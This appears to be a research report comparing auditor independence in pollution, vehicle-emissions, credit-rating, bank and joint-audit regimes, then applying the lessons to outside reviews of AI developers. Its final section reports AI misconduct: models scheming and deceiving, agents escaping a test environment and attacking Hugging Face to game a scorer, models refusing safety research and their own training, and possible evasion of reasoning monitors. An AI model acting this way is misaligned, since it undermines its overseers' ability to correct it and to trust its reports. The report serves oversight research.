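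Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but didn't adopt them. In August 2025 the national government issued its own rules for private environmental auditors, the Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules call for random assignment and forbid auditors to have other financial ties to the firms they audit. But they leave fees to later guidelines and allow a firm to commission an audit of itself. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest that can arise from how auditors are paid.

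### Competition among car-testing stations

Auditors in Gujarat competed partly on price, but competition can corrupt assessors even when the price is fixed. This has happened in New York State, where private garages test whether cars meet legal exhaust limits. A driver whose car fails may face expensive repairs, so drivers have a reason to prefer a lenient garage, and a garage that passes them may gain years of servicing and repair work. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed. Some garages tested a cleaner car in place of the customer's.

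*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages in New York. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each extra competitor, up to the sixth, made garages more lenient, but by a smaller amount each time. Competition increased leniency more at new garages, which had few regular customers, than at established ones. It had less effect on garages whose customers were less likely to leave.

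The study was observational, so areas with many garages might simply have had cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues used a change in testing technology to help separate the two explanations. Mechanics tested cars built before 1996 by measuring exhaust at the tailpipe, and could temporarily adjust a bad car so that it passed. From 2004 onwards, they tested newer cars by reading results from the car's built-in computer. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which is hard to explain by cleaner cars alone.

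This is a problem for proposals such as Ball's, in which private bodies would compete to certify AI developers. If a developer can switch certifiers after a bad result, each certifier has the same reason to be lenient as a garage with six competitors nearby. The New York results also suggest that the problem could be partly reduced by basing certification, as far as possible, on evidence that the certifier can't easily alter.

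### Credit ratings and shopping for an honest opinion

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the ratings, but the borrower usually pays for them. Two agencies, Moody's and S&P, dominated the business for a long time before a third, Fitch, became a serious competitor.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from the two older agencies went up as competition from Fitch increased. The ratings also became worse at predicting which borrowers would default, and they corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded, which are a separate measure of how risky a borrower seems. If ratings had gone up because companies had become safer, they should have stayed just as informative.

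Shopping can also mislead people when every assessor is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows this with a mathematical model in which agencies make honest mistakes and the borrower picks which rating to publish. Suppose each agency's rating is right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of one notch on the rating scale. If the borrower gets two independent ratings and publishes only the higher one, the published rating will be about 0.56 notches too high on average. With three agencies, it will be about 0.85 notches too high.

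The bias grows with the size of the raters' honest mistakes. If the debt is complicated enough that their errors have a standard deviation of two notches, the highest of three ratings will be about 1.7 notches too high on average. Skreta and Veldkamp's model therefore predicts the most inflation for the most complex products. Investors could correct for the inflation if they knew how many ratings the borrower had obtained, but they often don't.

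An AI developer could do the same by commissioning three confidential evaluations and publishing the most reassuring one. A backcheck of the published evaluation would find careful, honest work. Outsiders could notice the selection only if the developer disclosed every evaluation it had commissioned, including any it stopped early.

Griffin and Tang (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams within a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations (investments built from pools of loans or bonds). The internal surveillance team made more accurate judgements than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings, and the differences in accuracy predicted which ratings the agency would later downgrade. As in Gujarat, assessors in the same organisation gave different answers under different pressures. This is also some evidence that an internal team can do good work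 if it is kept away from sales.

Strobl and Xia (2011) compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake.

### Reputation and the fear of lawsuits

An auditor known for false reports has nothing valuable to sell, so concern for its reputation might keep it honest even if its clients pay it. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, challenge Becker and Milbourn's finding that competition inflated company ratings. Fitch had a larger market share in some industries than in others, and those industries might have had higher ratings for unrelated reasons. Once Bae and colleagues allowed for such differences, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn's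 finding is therefore less secure than the evidence from Gujarat, where the researchers assigned the treatment at random.

Evidence from company accounts also suggests that auditors can resist their clients. If an auditor has serious doubts that a company can stay in business, it must include a warning in its report, which clients dislike. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who earned higher fees from a client were no less likely to issue the warning. They concluded that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the benefit of keeping the client happy. But almost all auditors in this market are paid by the companies they audit, so the study can't show how they would behave if somebody else chose and paid them.

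Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They think reputation works better in markets with only a few auditors, where each has more to lose. But they say American experience shows that even very concentrated markets don't reliably produce honest reports without a regulator's oversight.

Reputation and lawsuits work best at keeping auditors honest when mistakes are discovered and can be traced to the auditor. If a company collapses a month after a clean audit, its shareholders can sue the auditor. But nobody can trace a case of asthma to the garage that passed a particular car in an emissions test. AI audits could resemble either case. A filter that fails in public would embarrass the auditor who approved it, but a lenient auditor who is lucky can go undetected for years, just as a single approver can.

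### What carries over to AI audits

The argument against letting firms choose their own auditors is at least as strong for AI as for factories. An audit team in Gujarat could work for up to 15 plants a year, so it could bear to lose one client. Only a few companies build frontier models, and an evaluator that loses one as a client may lose much of its income and its access to that company's models. Assigning and paying evaluators centrally would reduce the pressure to please these companies.

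However, random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI audits than it was in Gujarat, because AI auditors are scarce and Gujarat had dozens of audit firms certified to do the same standard job. A new auditor also has to learn how the developer's systems work. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time.

Backchecks would suit some parts of an AI audit very well. Suppose an auditor reports that a filter blocked 98% of 1,000 dangerous requests. Another body could send the same requests to the same version of the model and filter. If the filter blocked only 80% of them this time, the auditor would have to explain the difference. In one respect this is easier than checking a factory, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the system the auditor tested, while a factory's emissions may change in the ten days between two visits.

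But repeating a test will not correct a fault in the test itself. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that could detect a test and change how the cars behaved. Data from cars on the road were far more reliable than the test results. For an AI model that can recognise a test, the nearest equivalent would be to check records of its behaviour in ordinary use, or to make the backcheck look like ordinary use.

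The largest difference from Gujarat is that there is no agreed way to measure a model's safety. In Gujarat the law set a limit for each pollutant, and auditors and backcheckers measured it with the same equipment and procedures. If two readings taken close together differed widely, somebody had probably made a mistake or lied. Whether a model could significantly help someone build a biological weapon depends on that person's skill, the tools available and how long they keep trying. One evaluator might find a dangerous ability in two weeks that another missed in two days, and both reports could be honest.

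Paying for accuracy would then be risky. Gujarat could reward auditors for matching the backcheck because the backcheck was close to the truth. If a regulator paid AI evaluators to match a second evaluator's opinion, an evaluator who found a danger that others usually miss would lose money by reporting it. The regulator could still pay for accuracy on results that others can reproduce, such as the filter's blocking rate. For the overall judgement of risk, it could pay the same fee whatever the conclusion and publish the evaluator's reasoning so that other experts can challenge it.

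## What happened when a second assessor was added or took turns with the first?

Many organisations require two people to approve a payment or a contract, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. It should make corruption harder, because a briber has to win over both people. Economists have tested the rule in laboratories, where volunteers play bribery games for small sums. There is also evidence from real assessors who took turns examining the same banks or signed the same company audit together.

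### Two officials who had to agree

Schikora ran one of these games with 192 participants at the University of Munich (*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, 2011). One player, the briber, could send an official up to 12 points, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the points, or accept them and then decide whether to do the briber a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 points, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. The public's loss came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors without Borders.

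With a bribe of 5, for example, the briber and the official would each be 11 points ahead if the official did the favour. An official who took the money and did nothing would be 15 points ahead. But the same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who cheated the briber could expect smaller bribes later, or none.

In some groups, two officials had to make these decisions together. Each chose separately at first. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed they could exchange messages for a minute. Any disagreement after that counted as a refusal, so either official could block the deal.

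Lone officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to share it. If the officials in a pair had decided independently, each agreeing 25% of the time, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25).

Pairs turned down bribes about as often as lone officials did, but they were more likely to deliver the favour after taking the money. Lone officials were therefore less reliable partners for the briber, though not necessarily more honest. Pairs also seemed to bargain better. They tended to grant favours for large bribes but not for small ones, which taught the briber to pay more.

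The power to block a deal did little to prevent favours, because officials who wanted to refuse often gave in. When two officials disagreed at first about doing a favour, they ended up doing it 73% of the time if each received the full bribe and 53% of the time if they shared it.

The recorded messages help explain this. Schikora sorted 132 statements from 22 pairs and found that only 12% mentioned the harm to others, while 56% were about how to earn more from the briber over time. One official wrote, "Let us cooperate, otherwise we won't get any profit in the next period(s)". When someone mentioned the harm, an argument about future profit followed in the same conversation more than three-quarters of the time, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

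The experiment had only 28 pairs of officials and tested a different arrangement from the one Kofman and Lawarree recommend. In their scheme, auditors report separately, and an auditor who exposes a lie earns a reward. Schikora's officials decided jointly, with no reward for exposing a colleague who wanted to cooperate with the briber. Blocking a favour saved both officials the cost of granting it in that round but put their future bribes at risk. The result is a reason to be cautious about committees in which an internal and an outside auditor must agree on a verdict, especially if both expect to deal with the same developer for years.

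### Does it matter whether they can talk?

Other experiments have produced mixed results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups of three in Germany and China. Group members could talk and had to agree on a decision. In both countries, groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering bribes and when taking them, but German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. The study's data set, published as *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai, a larger sample than Schikora's.

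Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) added a second briber instead of a second assessor in *Do two bribe less than one?*. The two had to agree before they could pay a bribe. This made no difference when they played a single round, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

Horten (2018) points out in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* that the bribers in that experiment could not communicate. Horten, then a student at the University of Passau, noticed that the four-eyes rule had failed in the experiments where people could talk and worked in the one where they couldn't. She tested whether communication made the difference with 177 people in a game where a bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it. Some pairs could chat for 30 seconds before deciding, and the others had no contact.

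Chatting hardly changed how often officials accepted a bribe, with 52% accepting compared with 50% of those who couldn't chat. But the share of bribes that both officials accepted rose from 25% to 41%. The 25% is what we would expect if each official independently accepted half the time. Officials who could chat made the same choice 79% of the time. The correlation between the two officials' decisions, the same measure used for auditors' misses, rose from about zero to about 0.6.

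This is weak evidence by itself because it comes from a seminar paper, the participants received snacks instead of cash, and the harm to society was a torn sheet of blank paper. Bribers also offered fewer bribes when the officials could chat, which partly offset the effect. Still, it is the most direct test of communication among these experiments, and it fits Laffont's conclusion that two regulators lose much of their value if they can compare findings before dealing with the company.

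In *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019) found that requiring two people reduced corruption, apparently because it made the outcome of a bribe harder to predict. The benefit disappeared when they added a go-between who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept. In a small field such as AI evaluation, a consultant who had worked with most of the auditors could play a similar role.

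Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* compared fixed pairs of bribers and officials with pairs that changed at random every round. Changing partners cut bribes by almost half and harmful decisions by about two-thirds, because neither side could build trust. However, U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* warns that almost all the evidence for rotation comes from economic models and laboratory experiments, and that unfair or careless rotation may increase corruption.

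### Bank examiners who take turns

American banks provide a much larger test with real assessors. A state-licensed bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve for banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the others. Examiners visit the bank, review its files and loans, and rate it from 1 (the best) to 5. A worse rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and make it harder to get approval for a merger.

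Comparing two regulators is usually hard because banks can choose a licence partly to get the regulator they prefer. A 1994 law largely removed this problem for many state-licensed banks by having state and federal examiners take turns on a fixed schedule. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their latest examination take part. Their examiner changes every 12 or 18 months, so neither the banks nor the examiners can choose the timing. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used the schedule to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

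Both sides applied the same rules, but federal examiners were consistently stricter. The table gives their share of all the changes in ratings.

| Type of state-licensed bank | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve System | 73% | 35% |
| Other banks, examined by the FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

Agarwal and colleagues say federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The overall split was 62 to 38, or about 1.6 times as often, but the ratio was 2.7 among Federal Reserve member banks. The gap was widest in the management-quality part of the rating, where examiners have the most discretion.

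State examiners then reversed much of the federal examiners' downgrade. The average rating was about 0.07 points worse after a first federal examination, then improved by about 0.05 after the state examination that followed. This pattern repeated as the examiners alternated, and ratings slowly worsened overall.

Under federal examiners, banks also held more capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits. They did not lend less, at least in the short run. Some of these changes began in the six months before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for stricter examiners. If so, the true gap between the two sets of examiners may be larger than the ratings show.

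### Taking turns compared with examining together

Before the rotation began, state and federal regulators oversaw many of these banks at the same time, so the change shows what happened when two assessors switched from working side by side to alternating. Agarwal and colleagues followed state-licensed banks for two years before and after the change and compared them with similar federally licensed banks whose supervision stayed much the same.

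After the rotation started, the state-licensed banks received better ratings than the comparison group. They held slightly less capital relative to their assets and reported fewer bad loans. Their costs also fell, as intended by the law, which was meant to spare banks two sets of examinations.

The likely reason is that the stricter examiner now came half as often. The study can't separate this from any effect of alternation itself, and it assumes that the stricter examiner had prevailed when both were present. Either way, if an outside auditor examined only every second release of an AI model, the developer's own staff would have a chance to reverse the auditor's conclusions before it returned.

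Alternation also makes disagreements hard to interpret. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated an auditor's measurement within days, but the second bank examiner arrived a year or more after the first, by which time the bank might have improved. Averaging over thousands of examinations on a fixed schedule shows that one side is more lenient, but a supervisor still can't tell which side was right about a particular bank.

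### Was the leniency harmful?

To check whether the stricter ratings were also more accurate, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to banks afterwards. The gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of the government's emergency aid from the financial crisis, and where the FDIC had to sell failed banks' assets at bigger discounts.

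They found a similar pattern for individual banks. A bank was more likely to become a "problem bank", one with a rating of 4 or 5, if federal examiners had rated it much more harshly than state examiners in the past. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap raised the likelihood by about 40%. The result held after they accounted for the bank's earlier ratings and for how much the examiners disagreed in either direction, so it wasn't simply due to complicated banks causing more disagreement.

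The problem-bank result has a weakness, because the examiners whose strictness is in question also decide which banks get a 4 or 5. Bank failures and unpaid aid are more independent measures, but the study compares them across states, which differ in many other ways. These results do not prove that leniency caused the failures, as the economists acknowledge, but they make it less likely that federal examiners were merely too harsh.

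In a reply to the first version of the study, the state regulators' professional association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012), argued that state and federal examiners don't really work separately. It said they share their findings, often attend the same examinations and talk to each other before a downgrade. It also said that both sides decide the rating in a joint examination, whichever is formally in the lead.

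This correction is fair, but it doesn't explain the gap. Consultation should make the two sides' ratings more alike, so completely separate examiners might have differed even more. The economists also report that their results hold without the larger banks that the FDIC and the states examine jointly.

CSBS had a stronger case when it argued that the harsher rating isn't necessarily the correct one. Examiners have to use judgement, and a state examiner may know why a local bank's troubles are less serious than they look to a federal examiner. CSBS called the difference in outlook a "natural and productive tension". It also pointed out that the largest banks, which needed the biggest rescues in the financial crisis, were under federal supervision and never received "problem" status. So federal examiners who are strict with small banks may not be strict with the largest ones.

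### Why the explanation changed

Versions of the study differ on whether capture explains the leniency. In the first version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012), the economists wrote that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states. One piece of evidence was that state examiners were especially lenient with large banks. State banking departments charge fees in proportion to a bank's assets, so they lose the most income when a large bank switches to a federal licence.

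CSBS objected that the paper contained no evidence of capture and insulted the officials concerned. The 2013 version still found extra leniency towards large banks, but treated it as ambiguous because large banks not only pay more in fees but also employ more local people and are harder to understand.

That version directly tested three explanations for the gap between federal and state ratings. Concern for the local economy had the most support. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap grew by about 50%. A shortage of resources also seemed to matter, because states that spent more of their budget on training were closer to the federal standard. The evidence didn't support the third explanation, corruption. States with more convictions of corrupt officials, for instance, didn't have more lenient bank examiners.

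*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, keeps this explanation. It attributes the differences to how much weight regulators give to local conditions and, to some extent, to resources. It finds no support for regulators' self-interest as an explanation.

The evidence against self-interest is weaker than this suggests. The economists tested whether examiners went easy on future employers by using online CVs to estimate how many state examiners later took jobs in finance. States where more of them did so were stricter, which counts against the theory. But the economists also treat this figure as a sign of the examiners' skill, and skilled examiners could be strict on average yet lenient towards the one bank that might hire them. The versions of the paper also disagree about experience. States with more experienced examiners looked more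 lenient in the 2012 version and stricter in the 2013 version, after a change of method.

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a state official who spares a weak bank to protect local jobs is captured only if the banks worked to bring that about. Either way, the bank's problems go uncorrected for longer, so the harm may be much the same. A government that relied on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue could become similarly lenient without any lobbying. The federal examiners were useful as a second opinion partly because they had less reason to care about one state's economy.

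### Risk models that banks write themselves

In the bank examinations, both assessors were public officials. The closest parallel in banking to an AI developer's self-assessment is a bank's internal risk model. Regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. Since the 2000s, regulators have let many large banks estimate that risk with their own models, provided a supervisor approves each model first.

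This gives the bank a reason to underestimate defaults, because if its model predicts fewer of them, it needs less capital and can earn more from the same money. The supervisor's approval is supposed to prevent this. In Germany, banks introduced their models for one group of loans at a time, and supervisors withheld approval until they felt comfortable that a model was reliable.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined individual German loans and found that banks systematically underreported the loans' risk, more so where they had more to gain. Large banks, which could afford to build risk models, benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

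An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, put the error at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If a model predicted that 100 out of 10,000 borrowers would default, an error of that size would mean that 150 to 200 did. Banks also charged higher interest on loans covered by the new models, which suggests that their lending staff knew the loans were riskier than the reports to the regulator implied.

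The supervisors had examined these models before approving them, so a second review of the method did not catch the error. A technically sound model can still produce estimates that are too low because of the data and assumptions the bank chooses. Researchers found the error by comparing the predictions with what borrowers did. AI developers' safety assessments have fewer such outcomes to check against, because the worst harms they consider are rare or have never happened.

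A later review by a different authority found many more faults. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks, including the models that national authorities had approved. Between 2016 and 2021 it carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks in its Targeted Review of Internal Models, and reported more than 5,000 findings. Its decisions raised the risk-weighted assets (loans and investments adjusted for their risk) calculated with the reviewed models by about €275 billion, or 12%. At the basic capital requirement of 8%, that increase requires about €22 billion more capital.

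The review shows how much a second assessor can find when it has its own staff, access to the bank and the power to make its conclusions binding. The ECB also had no earlier approval of its own to defend for most of these models. But the total doesn't measure how lenient the national authorities had been, because some models had aged since their approval and the ECB was also imposing a common reading of rules that countries had interpreted differently.

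Supervisors lose some of that advantage if they start to rely on the bank's own checks. Risk.net's *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* describes this worry in the United States, where supervisory agencies have been cutting staff and narrowing their work. Regulators and risk managers warned that supervisors could rely too much on banks' internal auditors, who might then face more pressure from the business units they audit.

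### Two firms auditing the same accounts

France requires companies that publish consolidated accounts, which cover a whole corporate group, to appoint two audit firms. The firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single report. This system is the closest large-scale example of two outside auditors working at the same time, but there is little clear evidence from it that two auditors are better than one.

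Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, looked for signs that companies had used accounting adjustments to inflate their profits. They found fewer signs where one of the two auditors belonged to the Big Four, the largest international networks, and fewer still where both did. This suggests that the choice of auditors matters, but every company in the study had two auditors, so it can't show whether a single good one would have done as well. More careful companies may also choose larger auditors, which could explain some of the difference.

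Denmark allows a better comparison because it dropped a similar rule for listed companies from 2005, after which some kept two auditors and others went down to one. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, found that joint audits cost more but did not produce measurably better accounts. Companies chose whether to keep the second auditor, so those that did may have differed in other ways. The study also judged audit quality by unusual accounting adjustments, a rough measure that could miss the rare disaster a second auditor is meant to prevent.

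The second firm might add so little because each auditor may leave the hard work to the other, which economists call free-riding. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) argue this in a theoretical paper, *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* For example, suppose an extra check costs 12 and reduces the expected damages from a missed error by 20. A single auditor who would have to pay all the damages gains 8 by doing the check. If two auditors share the damages equally, the check saves each of them only 10, so neither has a reason to pay 12 for it, and the check isn't done.

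In Deng and colleagues' model, the danger arises when a large audit firm is paired with a small one, because the pair can gather less precise evidence than the large firm would have alone. The audited company may also be able to shop for an opinion by siding with whichever auditor takes the more favourable view.

Free-riding differs from collusion and correlated misses because it can occur even when both auditors are honest and skilled. It is most likely when they produce one report and share the blame for it. A regulator could reduce it by having the internal and outside auditors of an AI model each run the most important tests in full and sign separate reports, with each liable for its own mistakes. This would cost more than dividing the tests between them, but dividing them leaves most tests with only one assessor.

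## What have outside reviews of AI companies and AI products found?

Since 2025 a few AI companies have let outsiders examine their safety claims in some depth. The most useful cases for judging the value of a second assessment are those where an internal team and an outside organisation examined the same claim, and most of these come from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic drafted a trial report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding a flaw in code it writes for safety researchers or copying itself to computers outside the company. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent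 dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

Two groups reviewed Anthropic's Summer 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* reports that Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team had the same information as the writers, checked their facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. The outside reviewer, METR, is funded by donations and takes no fees from developers. Both groups saw the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. Anthropic also gave METR sample data from its tests and a draft of the internal team's review, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

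METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests. It then wanted to ask similar questions of employees who hadn't seen the official answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched Anthropic's answers. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the new model. The review mostly tested whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the facts the company supplied.

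Both reviewers accepted the conclusion but doubted parts of the argument. Anthropic's staff and software look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning that these models write out before they act. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad aim by something like instinct, without writing about it. This would be more likely if training had discouraged the model from revealing such thoughts.

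Anthropic had told METR that training put only negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised the report. Bowman and colleagues say that working with both review teams supported changes to how the company trains models.

Most of the other changes were to the text. Anthropic (2025) says that its later edits clarified the existing situation and did not add new safeguards. No decision depended on the report, because Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold at which Anthropic's policy would require a report. The model went on sale in May, three months before METR's official review began.

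### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. The internal team reviewed it, and METR again agreed that the risk was very low. METR had two major objections. It doubted Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and it said Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do.

Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. At first, three called this likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do this. METR worried that the follow-up might have put pressure on the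 five.

METR returned to the survey in the spring, when it reviewed a different Anthropic claim, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, which Anthropic had now shared. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's title and opening lines that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, and a heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".

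One of the five employees had never directly answered no. Anthropic had decided that this person was "clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. METR missed this and wrote in its earlier review that all five had changed their answers. It learned otherwise only when Anthropic gave it more detail. Anthropic's internal reviewers had also examined the report, but it still contained the miscount in late April.

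The error in one answer out of 16 would not have changed much, but it was in Anthropic's main evidence, which METR judged inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because of its own tests and the model's record in public use.

The table compares METR's three reviews.

| | Opus 4 sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Opus 4.6 automating research |
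|---|---|---|---|
| Official review | August–October 2025 | February–March 2026 | March–May 2026 |
| Did METR agree that the risk was low? | Yes | Yes, but with less confidence if the model had not been public for weeks | Yes, but not on the report's evidence alone |
| Effect of revisions on METR's list of issues | Fell from 23 to 12 | 8 removed | 2 removed, in expectation of corrections |
| Was the model already public? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
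| Could Anthropic block publication? | Informally understood to cover only leaks of confidential information | Yes | Yes |

### Did any release wait for a reviewer?

None of these three reviews could have delayed a release, because each began after the model was public. METR used the release as evidence, reasoning that if Opus 4.6 were very dangerous, somebody would probably have noticed after weeks or months of use. A reviewer deciding before release would not have that evidence. METR says that without evidence from outside Anthropic's report, it would have asked for much more information about automated research and might have rated some of the problems as critical. Its agreement in May therefore doesn't indicate that it would have approved the model in January.

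An outside reviewer came closer to affecting a release in 2025, when Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic's staff had also seen related problems, and the company released a later version after more training. Apollo's warning was unusually blunt, but Anthropic might have fixed the problem just as quickly without it.

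Outside review has not become routine for the more recent risk reports. In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could now demand an outside review but had not asked for one. Anthropic had changed its threshold for help with new weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. It wrote that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. An outside reviewer could have asked whether the models met the old threshold and why Anthropic had changed the wording.

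### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI investigated the incident and asked the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to study it too. Both reports came out on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

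The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, found that the agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they hadn't earned. Press reports had mostly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the agents already had a way to produce them. Hiding the answer key better would therefore not have removed the motive.

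OpenAI's report contained the more embarrassing facts about the company. The company's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. It admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It did not publish the instructions it had given the agents or answer Forlini's question about them.

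The two reports, published on the same day, provided only a limited check on each other. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. As with French companies' joint auditors, the two sides had largely divided the work, and only OpenAI assessed its own conduct.

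The outside team got more evidence within its scope by asking for it. Three researchers first spent two days at OpenAI's offices and found gaps in the data. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. There was still far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

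Developers can also assess each other's models. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tests to check the other's models for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping with crimes. They switched off some of the usual safeguards to see how the models would behave without them. Each company published its findings that August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that Anthropic found no extreme misalignment in any model it tested. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved worse than comparable Claude models, especially in helping people who wanted to misuse them. The o3 result is more believable because Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that a rival's model behaved better than its own best one. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined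 to answer factual questions when they were unsure, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

A rival AI company has the skills and equipment to test another company's models and doesn't need that company's fees. However, two companies that test each other can also punish each other for harsh findings, much like the pairs who played together for ten rounds in the bribery experiments. Nobody has shown that this happened here. The models were already public, so neither company was risking a launch, and both had chosen to take part.

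### Tests by government institutes

The British and American governments each have an institute that tests frontier models, often before release and by agreement with the developer. In 2024 the institutes ran their first joint test, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American team got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public. The institutes published their results in November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and cautioned that their testing time had been limited.

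The UK AI Security Institute later tested a claim close to the one in Anthropic's sabotage reports. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models the role of coding assistant inside an AI laboratory and looked for attempts to undermine safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. These two models objected to the direction or scope of the research, or to taking part in their own training.

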